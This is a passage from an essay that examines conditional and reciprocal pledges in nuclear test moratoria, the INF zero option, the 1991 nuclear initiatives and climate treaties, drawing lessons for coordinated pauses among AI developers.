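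China signed on the same day as the United States and has long said that its domestic ratification procedures are under way. It has not formally made American ratification a condition, but many outside analysts believe it is waiting for Washington. American opponents of the treaty cite suspicions that China and Russia carry out small secret tests. India developed its nuclear weapons partly in response to China's. Pakistan can therefore point to India, India to China, and China and the United States to each other.

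Indonesia, one of the 44 states, said in 2009 that it would ratify once the United States had, but it changed its mind the next year and ratified in 2012 without waiting. This was easy for a country without nuclear weapons, and none of the eight listed states that had still not ratified followed.

Russia, by contrast, revoked its ratification in 2023. President Putin said that October that doing so would "mirror" the American position, and his spokesman said it would bring the two countries to a "common denominator", according to The Moscow Times (2023). The speaker of Russia's lower house complained that Russia had waited 23 years for the United States to ratify, China Daily (2023) reported. The formal letter of withdrawal, reproduced in the United Nations' *Russian Federation* (2023), gives no reason and confirms that Russia remains a signatory.

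The complaint about the long wait was fair, but the withdrawal added another country to the list of holdouts and gave American opponents of the treaty a new argument. Russia gave up little by withdrawing, because the treaty was not in force. Chernenko notes in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that Russia completed the last of the 32 monitoring facilities on its territory a month later. The Foreign Ministry promised to keep Russia's moratorium on testing but warned that a full-scale American test would "force us to act in the same way", according to TASS's *Russia intends to continue to comply with nuclear test moratorium*.

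### The moratoria

Governments tried three times to stop testing before they had a treaty that banned it completely.

| Period | Who moved first | What they asked in return | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1961 | The Soviet Union, in March 1958 | That the United States and Britain also stop | Almost three years, from November 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 |
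| 1985–1987 | The Soviet Union, in August 1985 | That the United States also stop | Almost 19 months | The Soviet Union resumed after the United States kept testing |
| 1990–1992 | The Soviet Union, which last tested in October 1990 and declared a moratorium a year later | That the United States also stop | Russia and the United States have kept theirs since | France broke its own moratorium in 1995 and stopped again in 1996 |

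The Soviet offer of March 1958 came just after the Soviet Union had finished a series of tests and just before the United States was due to begin one. The United States called the offer propaganda and went ahead with its tests, and the Soviet Union started testing again that September. By then President Eisenhower had offered to stop testing for a year from October 31, when talks on a test ban were to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviets carried out two more tests in early November before stopping. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise, but he kept to it anyway.

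At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, replied that his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union cited French testing and Western threats as reasons to resume. It then carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It must have been preparing the series while the moratorium was in place. Americans who opposed later moratoria often cited 1961 as proof that an uninspected halt benefits whoever secretly prepares to break it.

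The next conditional pledge was narrower, but it led to a treaty. In June 1963 President Kennedy said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. It needed only their three ratifications and took effect in October. France and China did not join, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. None of the three original members used this as a reason to resume atmospheric tests, though they all continued testing underground.

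In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing until the end of the year and offered to continue the halt if the United States joined. The Reagan administration replied that the Soviets had just finished a busy round of tests, that the United States could not adequately verify a ban, and that it needed tests to develop and maintain its weapons. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, while the United States carried out about two dozen tests. He also let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, install seismometers near the main Soviet test site. This partly answered the objection about verification, but Soviet restraint could not end American testing as long as the United States wanted tests for its own weapons.

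Domestic pressure did more than diplomacy to start the third attempt. Protests in Kazakhstan disrupted Soviet testing in 1989, and the last Soviet test took place in the Arctic on October 24, 1990. Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium in October 1991, and France suspended its tests in April 1992. That autumn, Congress imposed a nine-month halt on a reluctant President George H. W. Bush. Britain tested in Nevada, so it had to stop too. The law also banned American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date.

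In July 1993 President Clinton extended the American halt on condition that no other country tested. China tested that October. Clinton ordered preparations for a possible resumption, but the United States did not test, and he later extended the moratorium. Formal negotiations on the CTBT began in January 1994, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*. France carried out six more tests in 1995 and 1996, and China continued testing until July 1996, but neither Russia nor the United States resumed. The moratoria lasted long enough to produce a treaty partly because Clinton did not resume testing when China broke his condition. Eisenhower had also chosen to overlook a breach at the start of the looser 1958 moratorium.

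### Why the practice has held

If both sides are still testing, "we will stop if you stop" keeps them testing until one goes first. Once both have stopped, "we will not test unless you do" is just as conditional, but it keeps both from testing without requiring either to go first. This helps explain how Russia and the United States have refrained from testing for more than thirty years despite failing to agree on ratification. India and Pakistan have also kept the moratoria they declared after their 1998 tests.

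Stopping had also become a smaller sacrifice. By the 1990s the United States had the results of more than 1,000 tests, and it could check its warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. In 2025 Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, told Congress, "I would not advise testing," according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*. AI developers have no comparable substitute for training a better model, so the long success of the test moratorium is weak evidence that they would keep a similar one.

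Countries can also be fairly sure that nobody is carrying out large tests. The treaty provides for 337 monitoring facilities, and more than 90% are ready. Seismic stations detect shaking in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound underwater, infrasound stations pick up very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The preparatory organization in Vienna shares the data with the treaty's 188 signatories. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, which published it, says the system works better than the negotiators envisioned.

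The monitoring system is less reliable for small explosions. Robert Floyd, who heads the Vienna organization, puts its limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly a thirtieth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors could investigate a suspicious event on the ground only after the treaty takes effect. Any member could then request an inspection, and if 30 of the 51 countries on the executive council agreed, the team would have to arrive within six days of the request. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in 2026.

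### Testing "on an equal basis"

On October 29, 2025, just before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of "other countries' testing programmes" (The National, *US to 'immediately' resume nuclear weapons testing, Trump says*, 2025). The moratorium had allowed each country to test if another did, and Trump was saying that others already had.

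It was not clear what Trump meant. Former Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, in *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz on President Trump’s Remarks*, pointed out that Russia had recently tested new delivery systems, but that neither Russia nor China had carried out explosive tests since the 1990s. A few days after the post, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. China denied that it was testing, and the Kremlin warned that Russia would respond in kind if anyone resumed. Putin reacted to the ambiguous statement by telling his officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations.

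By February 2026 the administration had chosen the more serious interpretation. Tandon (2026) reports in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* that Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, ruled out a return to huge atmospheric explosions. But Yeaw said that "equal basis" presumed "a response to a prior standard", and that China and Russia had set that standard. He alleged that China carried out a small test at Lop Nur on June 22, 2020, and probably muffled it in a large underground cavity. China called the allegations "outright lies".

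Independent evidence has not settled the matter. Yeaw cited a magnitude 2.75 seismic event recorded in neighboring Kazakhstan and said it was very unlikely to be anything but an explosion. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion and no unusual activity at Lop Nur in satellite images. Floyd said his organization had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but a test below its detection limit could have gone unnoticed. Kimball calls the available seismic data inconclusive.

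The United States has not yet acted on the order. In March Thomas DiNanno, Yeaw's superior at the State Department, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing program would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). He did not rule out underground explosions, and he too said that alleged Russian and Chinese tests put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Yeaw later told a US military symposium that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume testing, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. In the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025), Kimball estimated that even contained underground tests would take at least 36 months to prepare.

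On September 24, 2026, Russia's Foreign Ministry said that American statements about starting those preparations threatened the moratorium, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Six days later the United States set off an underground explosion in Nevada, but NNSA (2026) described it as a chemical explosion meant to improve detection of small nuclear tests. By November 15 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, considered it "too optimistic" to completely rule out a return to testing, according to El Comercio's *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo*. He urged the nuclear states to keep their moratoria and repeated that Russia would respond if any country tested.

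Yeaw says the treaty is a "fig leaf" if its monitors cannot detect small tests that still teach a country something useful. He is right that the monitors can miss such tests, but on-site inspections would help to detect them. Those inspections are unavailable partly because the United States and China have not ratified the treaty. The two countries can therefore keep trading accusations and denials while neither accepts the inspections that might show who is right.

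Even if China did test in 2020, a general return to testing could help China more than the United States, which has carried out more than 20 times as many tests and has less to learn from new ones. Kimball instead wants the nuclear states to agree on voluntary measures at their former test sites to show that they are not carrying out banned explosions. The states could start before the treaty takes effect, without first settling what happened at Lop Nur.

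## The 1981 zero option and the 1991 nuclear reductions: an offer expected to fail, and a first move

On November 18, 1981, President Reagan offered to cancel the planned deployment of American medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped the ones it already had. Several officials expected the Soviets to refuse this "zero option", and some hoped they would. The Soviets refused, but six years later the two countries signed a treaty that went further than the offer. So a pledge can lead to an agreement even if the people who drafted it meant it as an excuse.

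The offer grew out of a conditional decision NATO had made in 1979. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit Western Europe with three warheads, and NATO announced that it would station 108 Pershing II missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Europe if negotiations failed. Wittner writes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that under Reagan's proposal, the Soviet Union would have removed about 1,100 missiles in return for an American promise not to deploy missiles the United States had not yet built.

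### Who expected a refusal

The clearest evidence is the CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF Scheduled for 12 November* (1981), a secret memo that the agency's head of arms-control intelligence wrote eight days before the speech. According to the memo, officials generally agreed that no conceivable deal was both negotiable with the Soviets and in America's interest. Their main aims for the talks were therefore political, to keep allied governments willing to accept the missiles and to convince the public that "Soviet intransigence" was preventing arms control.

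Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who championed the zero option, did not mind that it looked non-negotiable. In Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Perle recalls that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger hesitated at first because "he was afraid that the Soviets would accept it". Thomas Graham of the US arms-control agency called the offer "a formula for stalemate". The president's directive gave the American negotiators no fallback position.

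Other officials denied that they had designed the offer to fail, though they agreed that protests against nuclear weapons had influenced it. Reagan probably meant the offer sincerely. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker's *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It* describes an emerging view among historians that he consistently wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. The CIA memo also recommended a "credible" version of the offer that would benefit the United States if Moscow accepted. Reagan and Perle could therefore support the same proposal for opposite reasons, which makes it hard to judge whether a government or company is sincere from what one member wanted.

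### From refusal to treaty

Yuri Andropov, who became the Soviet leader in November 1982, rejected the offer as one-sided. "Let no one expect unilateral disarmament from us," he said, according to Time. The Soviets proposed instead that each side reduce its missiles and bombers in Europe from 1,000 to 300 by 1990, and eventually to zero. Their plan began with a freeze, which would have stopped the American deployment before it started.

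That summer the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, had privately worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, during a walk in the woods outside Geneva. According to Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*, Nitze would have given up the Pershing II and kept some cruise missiles, in exchange for deep cuts in SS-20s. Both governments rejected the compromise, which counts against the sincerity of both. In March 1983, under pressure from European allies, Reagan proposed an interim agreement that stopped short of zero. NATO began deploying its missiles that November, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

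In January 1986, ten months after coming to power, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, the plan came from the Soviet General Staff, and its drafters also thought the other side would almost certainly refuse. But Gorbachev took the plan seriously, which made it harder for his generals to oppose deep cuts. Some of Reagan's advisers wanted to dismiss it as a publicity stunt. Reagan disagreed and wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down."

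At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev accepted the zero option in substance, but only as part of a package that would also limit the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield. In February 1987 he dropped that condition. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had argued that a separate agreement on the missiles in Europe was the way to make progress before Reagan left office. In April Gorbachev also agreed to give up the SS-23, a new missile that the Soviet side said had a range of only 400 kilometers. Savranskaya and Blanton found that Gorbachev and his foreign minister made this concession while the chief of the General Staff was out of the room.

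Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on December 8, 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, including those in Asia. By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Gassert and colleagues point out that these made up only 3% to 4% of the two arsenals. The treaty also let both countries keep the warheads.

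Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles and could visit listed bases at short notice. They also kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country. The inspections continued for 13 years.

### Did the missiles or the offer produce the deal?

Many of Reagan's admirers credit the deployment rather than the offer. A example with made-up numbers shows why this is plausible. Suppose the Soviet Union counted giving up its missiles as a loss of 6, and living with the American ones as a loss of 10. In 1981 Moscow could hope that protests in Western Europe would stop the deployment. If it put the chance of that at 50%, refusing the offer meant an expected loss of 5, so refusing was the better choice. Once the American missiles had arrived, refusing meant a loss of 10, so accepting was better.

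Moscow's hope was reasonable. The CIA memo notes that Perle himself believed the allied governments would not accept the missiles in the end. The deployment worried Gorbachev, who later wrote that the treaty "removed a pistol held to our head". A Pershing II could reach its Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes, while the Soviet missiles covered by the treaty could not reach the American mainland.

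But the deployment first led the Soviets to leave the talks. Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, faced the same missiles as Gorbachev and did not accept the zero option, so the deployment was not enough by itself to bring an agreement. Either they still hoped to reverse it or they thought accepting would mean a loss greater than 10. For Gorbachev the loss was smaller. He considered the arms race ruinous for the Soviet economy, and after two summits he had begun to trust Reagan.

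He was also willing to let inspectors in. American officials had decided in 1981 that they could not verify an agreement with satellites and other remote monitoring alone, and the Soviet Union had traditionally resisted inspections on its territory. By the spring of 1987, according to Savranskaya and Blanton, Soviet proposals for inspections went beyond what the United States would accept.

The original offer mattered most at the end, when the Soviets had agreed to it and the United States had to decide whether to follow through. Some American officials were still looking for ways to keep the missiles. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified documents, describes a Pentagon proposal to convert Pershing IIs into shorter-range missiles and give them to West Germany. Weinberger argued for keeping some missiles with non-nuclear warheads, but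 Reagan overruled him. *Milestones*, a history of American diplomacy, observes that the administration was more inclined to consider the zero option because it had originally proposed it. Reagan had made the offer to a worldwide television audience, and withdrawing it would have proved the protesters right about him.

NATO probably had to deploy its missiles to get a deal, since Moscow had little reason to trade away its own while NATO might still decide not to deploy. The offer then gave Gorbachev definite terms to accept. This is a weak precedent for an AI developer racing ahead now to have something to trade later, because NATO had said in advance which missiles it would give up and what it wanted in return. Inspectors can also watch a missile being crushed, but a developer that deletes a model may have kept a copy.

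The Soviet government could also have met the zero option's condition at any time without anyone else's consent, which no government can do with Hassabis's "unless the whole world agrees." The Soviet leaders of 1981 found the condition unacceptable, but because the decision belonged to one government, one change of leader was enough for that government to accept it.

### September 1991: moving first

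President George H. W. Bush tried a different approach on September 27, 1991, announcing that the United States would give up most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise. Koch, who had worked on arms control for Bush's National Security Council, calls these measures "unilateral-reciprocal" in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018). He means that the United States would act on its own but challenge the Soviet Union to do something comparable. Only Bush's proposals for talks and a further treaty required Soviet agreement, and Bush told Gorbachev about the plan just hours before announcing it.

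The next morning American crews taxied their bombers away from the alert areas at 11 bases. By evening the United States had no bombers on alert for the first time in more than 30 years, according to Koch's 2012 study of the initiatives. Gorbachev replied on October 5, eight days after Bush's speech.

| Weapons | Bush, September 27 | Gorbachev, October 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Destroy all artillery shells and missile warheads, about 2,150 in total | Destroy all artillery shells, missile warheads and nuclear mines |
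| Short-range weapons at sea | Remove all from surface ships and attack submarines | Do the same |
| Long-range bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert |
| Long-range missiles on land | Take 450 off alert | Take 503 off alert |

Gorbachev also announced the one-year halt to nuclear testing described in the previous section. Bush made further cuts on January 28, 1992, and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, answered the next day. The initiatives helped halve the American stockpile between 1990 and 1994.

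The circumstances of 1991 help explain why moving first got results in eight days when the conditional offer had taken six years. By that September the Cold War was over, and the United States and the Soviet Union had just signed a treaty cutting their long-range weapons. The Warsaw Pact, Moscow's military alliance in Eastern Europe, had dissolved, so American short-range missiles in Germany mostly threatened countries that were becoming friends. A failed coup in Moscow in August had also raised fears that the Soviet government might lose control of its weapons. Bush gave up weapons that were now nearly useless to him to encourage Gorbachev to secure the Soviet weapons that worried both leaders.

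Moving this quickly also meant going without verification, since neither country had to report how many short-range warheads it had or let inspectors count them. In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had not fully kept its promises about warheads for its ground forces. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that the measures had been acts of goodwill, not obligations. Recent American estimates put Russia's remaining short-range warheads at between 1,000 and 2,000, too wide a range for outsiders to tell how closely Russia has kept its promises. But negotiating inspections might have taken years, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991.

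### Osgood's small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood had worked out a theory of such moves, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule whether or not the other side has promised anything, and invites a response. The step should be easy to check and too small to endanger the side that takes it. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If the rival does not, the first side continues with small steps for a while, but keeps enough weapons to defend itself and resists any attempt to exploit its restraint.

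Osgood's method addresses the question of who goes first, which two conditional pledges leave open. In the assurance game from the background section, a developer that pauses while its rival races gets 0 instead of 2. If it first tries a pause with only a tenth of the stakes, it risks losing 0.2, and the rival's response gives it evidence of whether the rival is willing to stop. Suppose the developer starts out 60% confident that its rival is willing. Suppose also that every willing rival would match the small pause, and that a quarter of unwilling ones would match it for show. A matching pause then raises the developer's confidence to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25), or about 86%, which is above the two-thirds it needs for a full pause.

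Unwilling rivals can make the same statement as willing ones without giving anything up, which was Aumann's objection to cheap talk. Matching a step requires some sacrifice, so fewer of them should do it. But nearly all of them may match a very small step, in which case matching it is weak evidence of willingness. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1978 and found support for most of Osgood's rules, including announcing a step and then carrying it out as announced.

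Reassurance cannot help if the rival wants to continue no matter what the first side does. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing from 1985 to 1987 followed most of Osgood's rules, but it failed because the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing. Bush made his 1991 offer to a government that already had reasons to accept. His cuts were also much larger than the cautious first steps Osgood recommended, a risk he could take because he kept thousands of long-range weapons.

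### How the missile treaty ended

Reciprocity later helped end the INF Treaty. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty by developing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and said launchers at an American missile-defense base in Romania could also fire banned missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither government had a routine way to check the other's claims.

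President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the INF Treaty because of Russia's violations, and gave formal notice on February 1, 2019. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the next day, calling this a mirror response. The treaty expired on August 2. NATO's secretary general had said that the allies considered a Russian violation the "most plausible assessment", so the American accusation was stronger than Russia's. But China had never joined the treaty and was building missiles of the kind it banned, which gave both governments another reason to want to be free of its limits.

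Clinton had not answered China's 1993 nuclear test with an American one, but neither Trump nor Putin showed similar restraint in 2019. Putin did promise that Russia would not deploy the formerly banned missiles in any region until the United States did. In August 2025 his Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by that promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

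## Climate pledges that depended on what other countries did

The missile cases mostly involved two governments, but climate change involves nearly all of them, because greenhouse gases warm the whole planet wherever they come from. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and gets only a small part of the benefit, so its government has good reason to ask what the others will do. Since 1997, governments have tied their pledges to other countries' actions in several ways, with quite different results.

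### The Senate's condition for Kyoto

On July 25, 1997, less than five months before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel Resolution. The senators declared that the United States should not sign any agreement, at Kyoto or later, that set new limits for industrialized countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. They also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, according to the summary in Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*.

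The senators had said when they would refuse a treaty, but not when they would accept one. Even if China and India had met the first condition by agreeing to binding limits, the Senate could still have rejected the treaty as too expensive. The resolution did not say how much the United States would cut in return, or by when. Senators who wanted a broader treaty and senators who wanted no treaty at all could both vote for it, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of how many wanted a treaty that bound everyone.

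The requirement that developing countries accept limits in the same period also ruled out an obvious compromise, in which rich countries would start and poorer ones would follow at a fixed later date. Developing countries were unlikely to agree to start at the same time as rich countries, because rich countries had caused most of the warming up to then.

The resolution was not binding, as the former congressman Jack Kemp acknowledged in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997). But it was a credible warning, because the Senate has to approve treaties. It also recommended that a group of senators monitor the talks. Hagel, the group's chairman, and several colleagues went to Kyoto with the American delegation, according to Byrd's account in the Congressional Record's *Global Climate Change* (1998). The negotiators still agreed on a protocol that set limits only for industrialized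 countries, and the United States later withdrew from it.

The senators were right to care about which countries a treaty binds, since emissions growth in other countries can cancel out the cuts. Also in their defense, making offers to foreign governments was the president's job. But a condition that comes with no offer gives other countries no reason to meet it. Washington's warnings that China would race ahead on AI have the same weakness.

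### Europe's extra ten points

In February 2007, the European Union's environment ministers offered to cut emissions to 30% below the 1990 level by 2020 as part of a global agreement. The Council of the European Union set the conditions that other developed countries "commit themselves to comparable emission reductions" and that the more economically advanced developing countries contribute adequately. Without such an agreement, the EU would still cut emissions by 20%.

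The EU's climate pledge had a numerical target, a deadline and a part that did not depend on other countries. Stavros Dimas, the EU's environment commissioner, meant the unconditional part to help bring about the rest. To persuade the United States and others, he said, "we are going to set an example through unilateral commitment", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Spring summit may choose to make targets on renewables binding*. He wanted negotiations finished by the end of 2009.

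The weak part of the condition was the word "comparable". Suppose a country emitted 100 units in 1990 and 120 in 2005, and promises to emit 96 in 2020. It could claim a 20% cut by counting from 2005, while the EU, counting from 1990, would see a 4% cut. Someone else might compare the cost of the cuts, or emissions per person, and reach a third answer. The condition included no formula for choosing among these measures and no outside judge. According to the European Commission (2010), when European leaders restated the offer in March 2010, they were committed "to take a decision" to move to 30% if others did enough. The EU would therefore decide for itself whether the condition had been met.

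By then Dimas's deadline had passed, and the EU was still asking for the same global agreement. It would raise its target to 30% only if it got that agreement, comparable cuts from the other developed countries and adequate contributions from developing ones. The EU never moved to 30%, and its offer had no intermediate target, such as 25%, to use if only some countries did what it asked.

American diplomats suspected the EU's motives from the start. A leaked US cable, WikiLeaks' *Cable 07BRUSSELS809*, reported that most people saw the 30% offer as a "public relations ploy" to encourage Washington to discuss targets. The cable does not identify those people, and it was written by officials of the government that the offer was meant to pressure. Even if the offer was a ploy to get the United States to negotiate, it was an attempt to bring about the condition it depended on, which is more than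 the Senate had tried. The 20% target is better evidence of the EU's sincerity, because the EU committed to it regardless of what other countries did.

### Do conditional promises draw others in?

The extra cut may have been too small to influence anyone. If a bloc produced a tenth of the world's emissions in 1990, cutting its emissions by another ten percentage points would lower the 1990 world total by only 1%. Other governments would get a slightly cooler climate in return for rebuilding much of their energy supply. *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* (2012) instead estimated how one large emitter's cuts would change the cost of cutting emissions for the others.

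Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate leadership by conditional commitments*, tested conditional promises in a laboratory public good game, in which each player can keep money or pay it into a pool that benefits everyone. One player, the leader, made a conditional commitment, and the other three followed. The researchers varied how credible the commitment was and how much the followers would gain if the leader carried it out.

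A made-up example shows why both should matter. Four players have 10 tokens each, and each player receives 0.4 for every token in the pool. The leader promises to put in all 10 if the three followers put in 15 between them.

A follower who gives 5 tokens, as the other two do, keeps 5 and receives 10 from a pool of 25, for a total of 15. If that follower gives nothing, the leader gives nothing either, and the follower keeps 10 and receives 4 from the other two followers' tokens, for a total of 14. Giving is therefore slightly better if the leader keeps the promise. If there is only a 50% chance of that, giving yields 13 on average, which is less than the 14 from holding back. The chance has to be above 75% for giving to be the better choice. Giving also yields only 13 if the leader is reliable but promises just 5 tokens.

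Helland and colleagues found that credibility and a large benefit to followers can raise contributions, but that each had a significant effect only when the leader did not gain disproportionately from the group's efforts. This is surprising given the arithmetic above. If every token in the pool paid the leader 0.8 instead of 0.4, the leader would finish with 20 and the followers would still get 15, so a follower who cared only about money would have no reason to act differently. The most likely explanation is that people dislike paying for an arrangement that mostly enriches someone else, even when they also gain from it.

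Four people in a laboratory are a poor model of governments, which answer to voters and negotiate for years. But if Karpf is right that common limits would favor the leading AI company, the result suggests that this company's conditional pledge might be the least persuasive to rivals, unless it also gave up part of its lead.

Conditional climate pledges may be meant for voters at home. Voters often fear that climate policy will raise their costs while foreign competitors do nothing, and a pledge that depends on those competitors could reassure them. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (2023), Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger used three experiments in ten high-emitting countries to study how such pledges affect public opinion. They concluded that conditional commitments are better suited to raising domestic support for climate policy than to "unlocking more ambitious settlements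 between countries".

The experiments measured opinion, not what governments did next. More support at home might eventually help a government sign a bolder treaty, but a pledge can be popular without having any effect abroad.

### The 55% rules at Kyoto and Paris

Countries can also make a whole treaty conditional on enough of them joining. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement each needed at least 55 countries to join, together accounting for at least 55% of the emissions that the treaty counted. No particular country had to join, unlike the nuclear test ban, which requires all 44 countries on a list. Only a group with more than 45% of the counted emissions could keep either climate treaty out of force.

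The American withdrawal from Kyoto nearly made it impossible for the treaty to take effect. The treaty needed ratification by countries that produced at least 55 percent of the counted emissions. The United States and Russia together produced more than 45 percent, so once the United States withdrew, the treaty could not take effect unless Russia ratified it.

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a treaty takes effect only if countries with 55% of emissions join. If a country with 35% stays out, the others still have 65%, which is enough. If a second country with 15% also stays out, they have 50% and the treaty fails. Had the first country joined, the others would still have had 85% without the second. So when one large country stays out, it can give another a veto that the other did not have before, and the second country can ask for concessions in return for joining.

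Russia did join, and Kyoto took effect without the United States. Under the test ban's rule, the American withdrawal alone would have kept it from taking effect. A percentage is therefore an easier condition to meet than a list of named countries, though countries still have to check how much they can lose before a single country can block the agreement.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 took effect in under a year, probably in part because it required less of its members. Each country sets its own target and submits a new one every five years, so a government has less to fear from joining early. Emissions are also concentrated in a few large economies. The G20 countries account for 76% of the world total today, so most of them can together pass a threshold of 55% of global emissions even if some stay out. Harstad (2020) proposes a model to explain together why the Kyoto and Paris treaties differed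 in bargaining procedure, participation and enforcement.

The easier a treaty is to join, the weaker its entry into force is as evidence about emissions. The UN Environment Programme's latest assessment compares countries' pledges with what limiting warming would require. According to its summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), 63 countries cut their annual emissions over the past decade by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Annual emissions therefore rose by a net 5.4 billion tonnes during a decade when the Paris Agreement was in force almost the whole time.

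Emissions might have grown faster without the agreement. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that they rose by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have risen by 0.8% a year since 2016. At the earlier rate, they would now be 8% or 9% higher. Some of the slowdown came from solar and wind power, which spread faster than even optimistic forecasts had predicted, although UNEP also sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions.

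Projected warming has fallen as well. According to IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large*, current policies pointed to just under 4°C of warming when countries adopted the agreement and just under 3°C in 2025. Changes in method account for an unknown part of the difference. But Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) finds that collective action has stalled for five years and that current policies would lead to 2.7°C of warming by 2100.

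The Paris Agreement has survived the loss of a major member. The United States has left for the second time, but by November 9, 2026, 163 parties had submitted pledges for the next round, according to *Draft text* (2026), which the COP31 Presidency prepared for that month's UN climate conference. Russia cited American inaction when it withdrew its ratification of the test ban. Most members of the Paris Agreement have not formally used the American exit to justify a similar withdrawal, though some may be doing less than they otherwise would have.

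### Pledges that depend on money

Under the Paris Agreement, many developing countries pledge to make one emissions cut with their own resources and a deeper one if they receive outside support, mostly finance. A government might offer to cut its emissions by 10% alone and by 25% if other countries help pay for wind farms and power lines. These conditions differ from the Senate's because a donor can meet them with a payment, without changing its own emissions.

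The conditional parts are also small compared with the gap between the emission levels countries have pledged and those consistent with a warming limit. CNA's *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports the UN's estimate of October 27, based on the pledges of 154 countries. The other figures in the table come from UNEP's 2025 assessment, as reported by Mail & Guardian and IISD.

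| Estimate | Unconditional pledges only | Conditional pledges also met |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in global emissions by 2035, from the 2019 level | 6% | 9% |
| Gap in 2030 for a 2°C limit | 12 billion tonnes | About 10 billion tonnes |
| Gap in 2030 for a 1.5°C limit | 20 billion tonnes | About 18 billion tonnes |
| Warming this century | 2.5°C | 2.3°C |

The conditional parts make up a third of the promised 9% cut, but a path to 2°C requires a cut of 37% by 2035, and a path to 1.5°C requires 60%. UNEP's 2026 assessment found that even if countries fully carried out their conditional pledges, 2035 emissions would be 6 billion tonnes above its scenario for keeping warming below 2°C. Rich countries' failure to pay is therefore a poor explanation for most of the shortfall.

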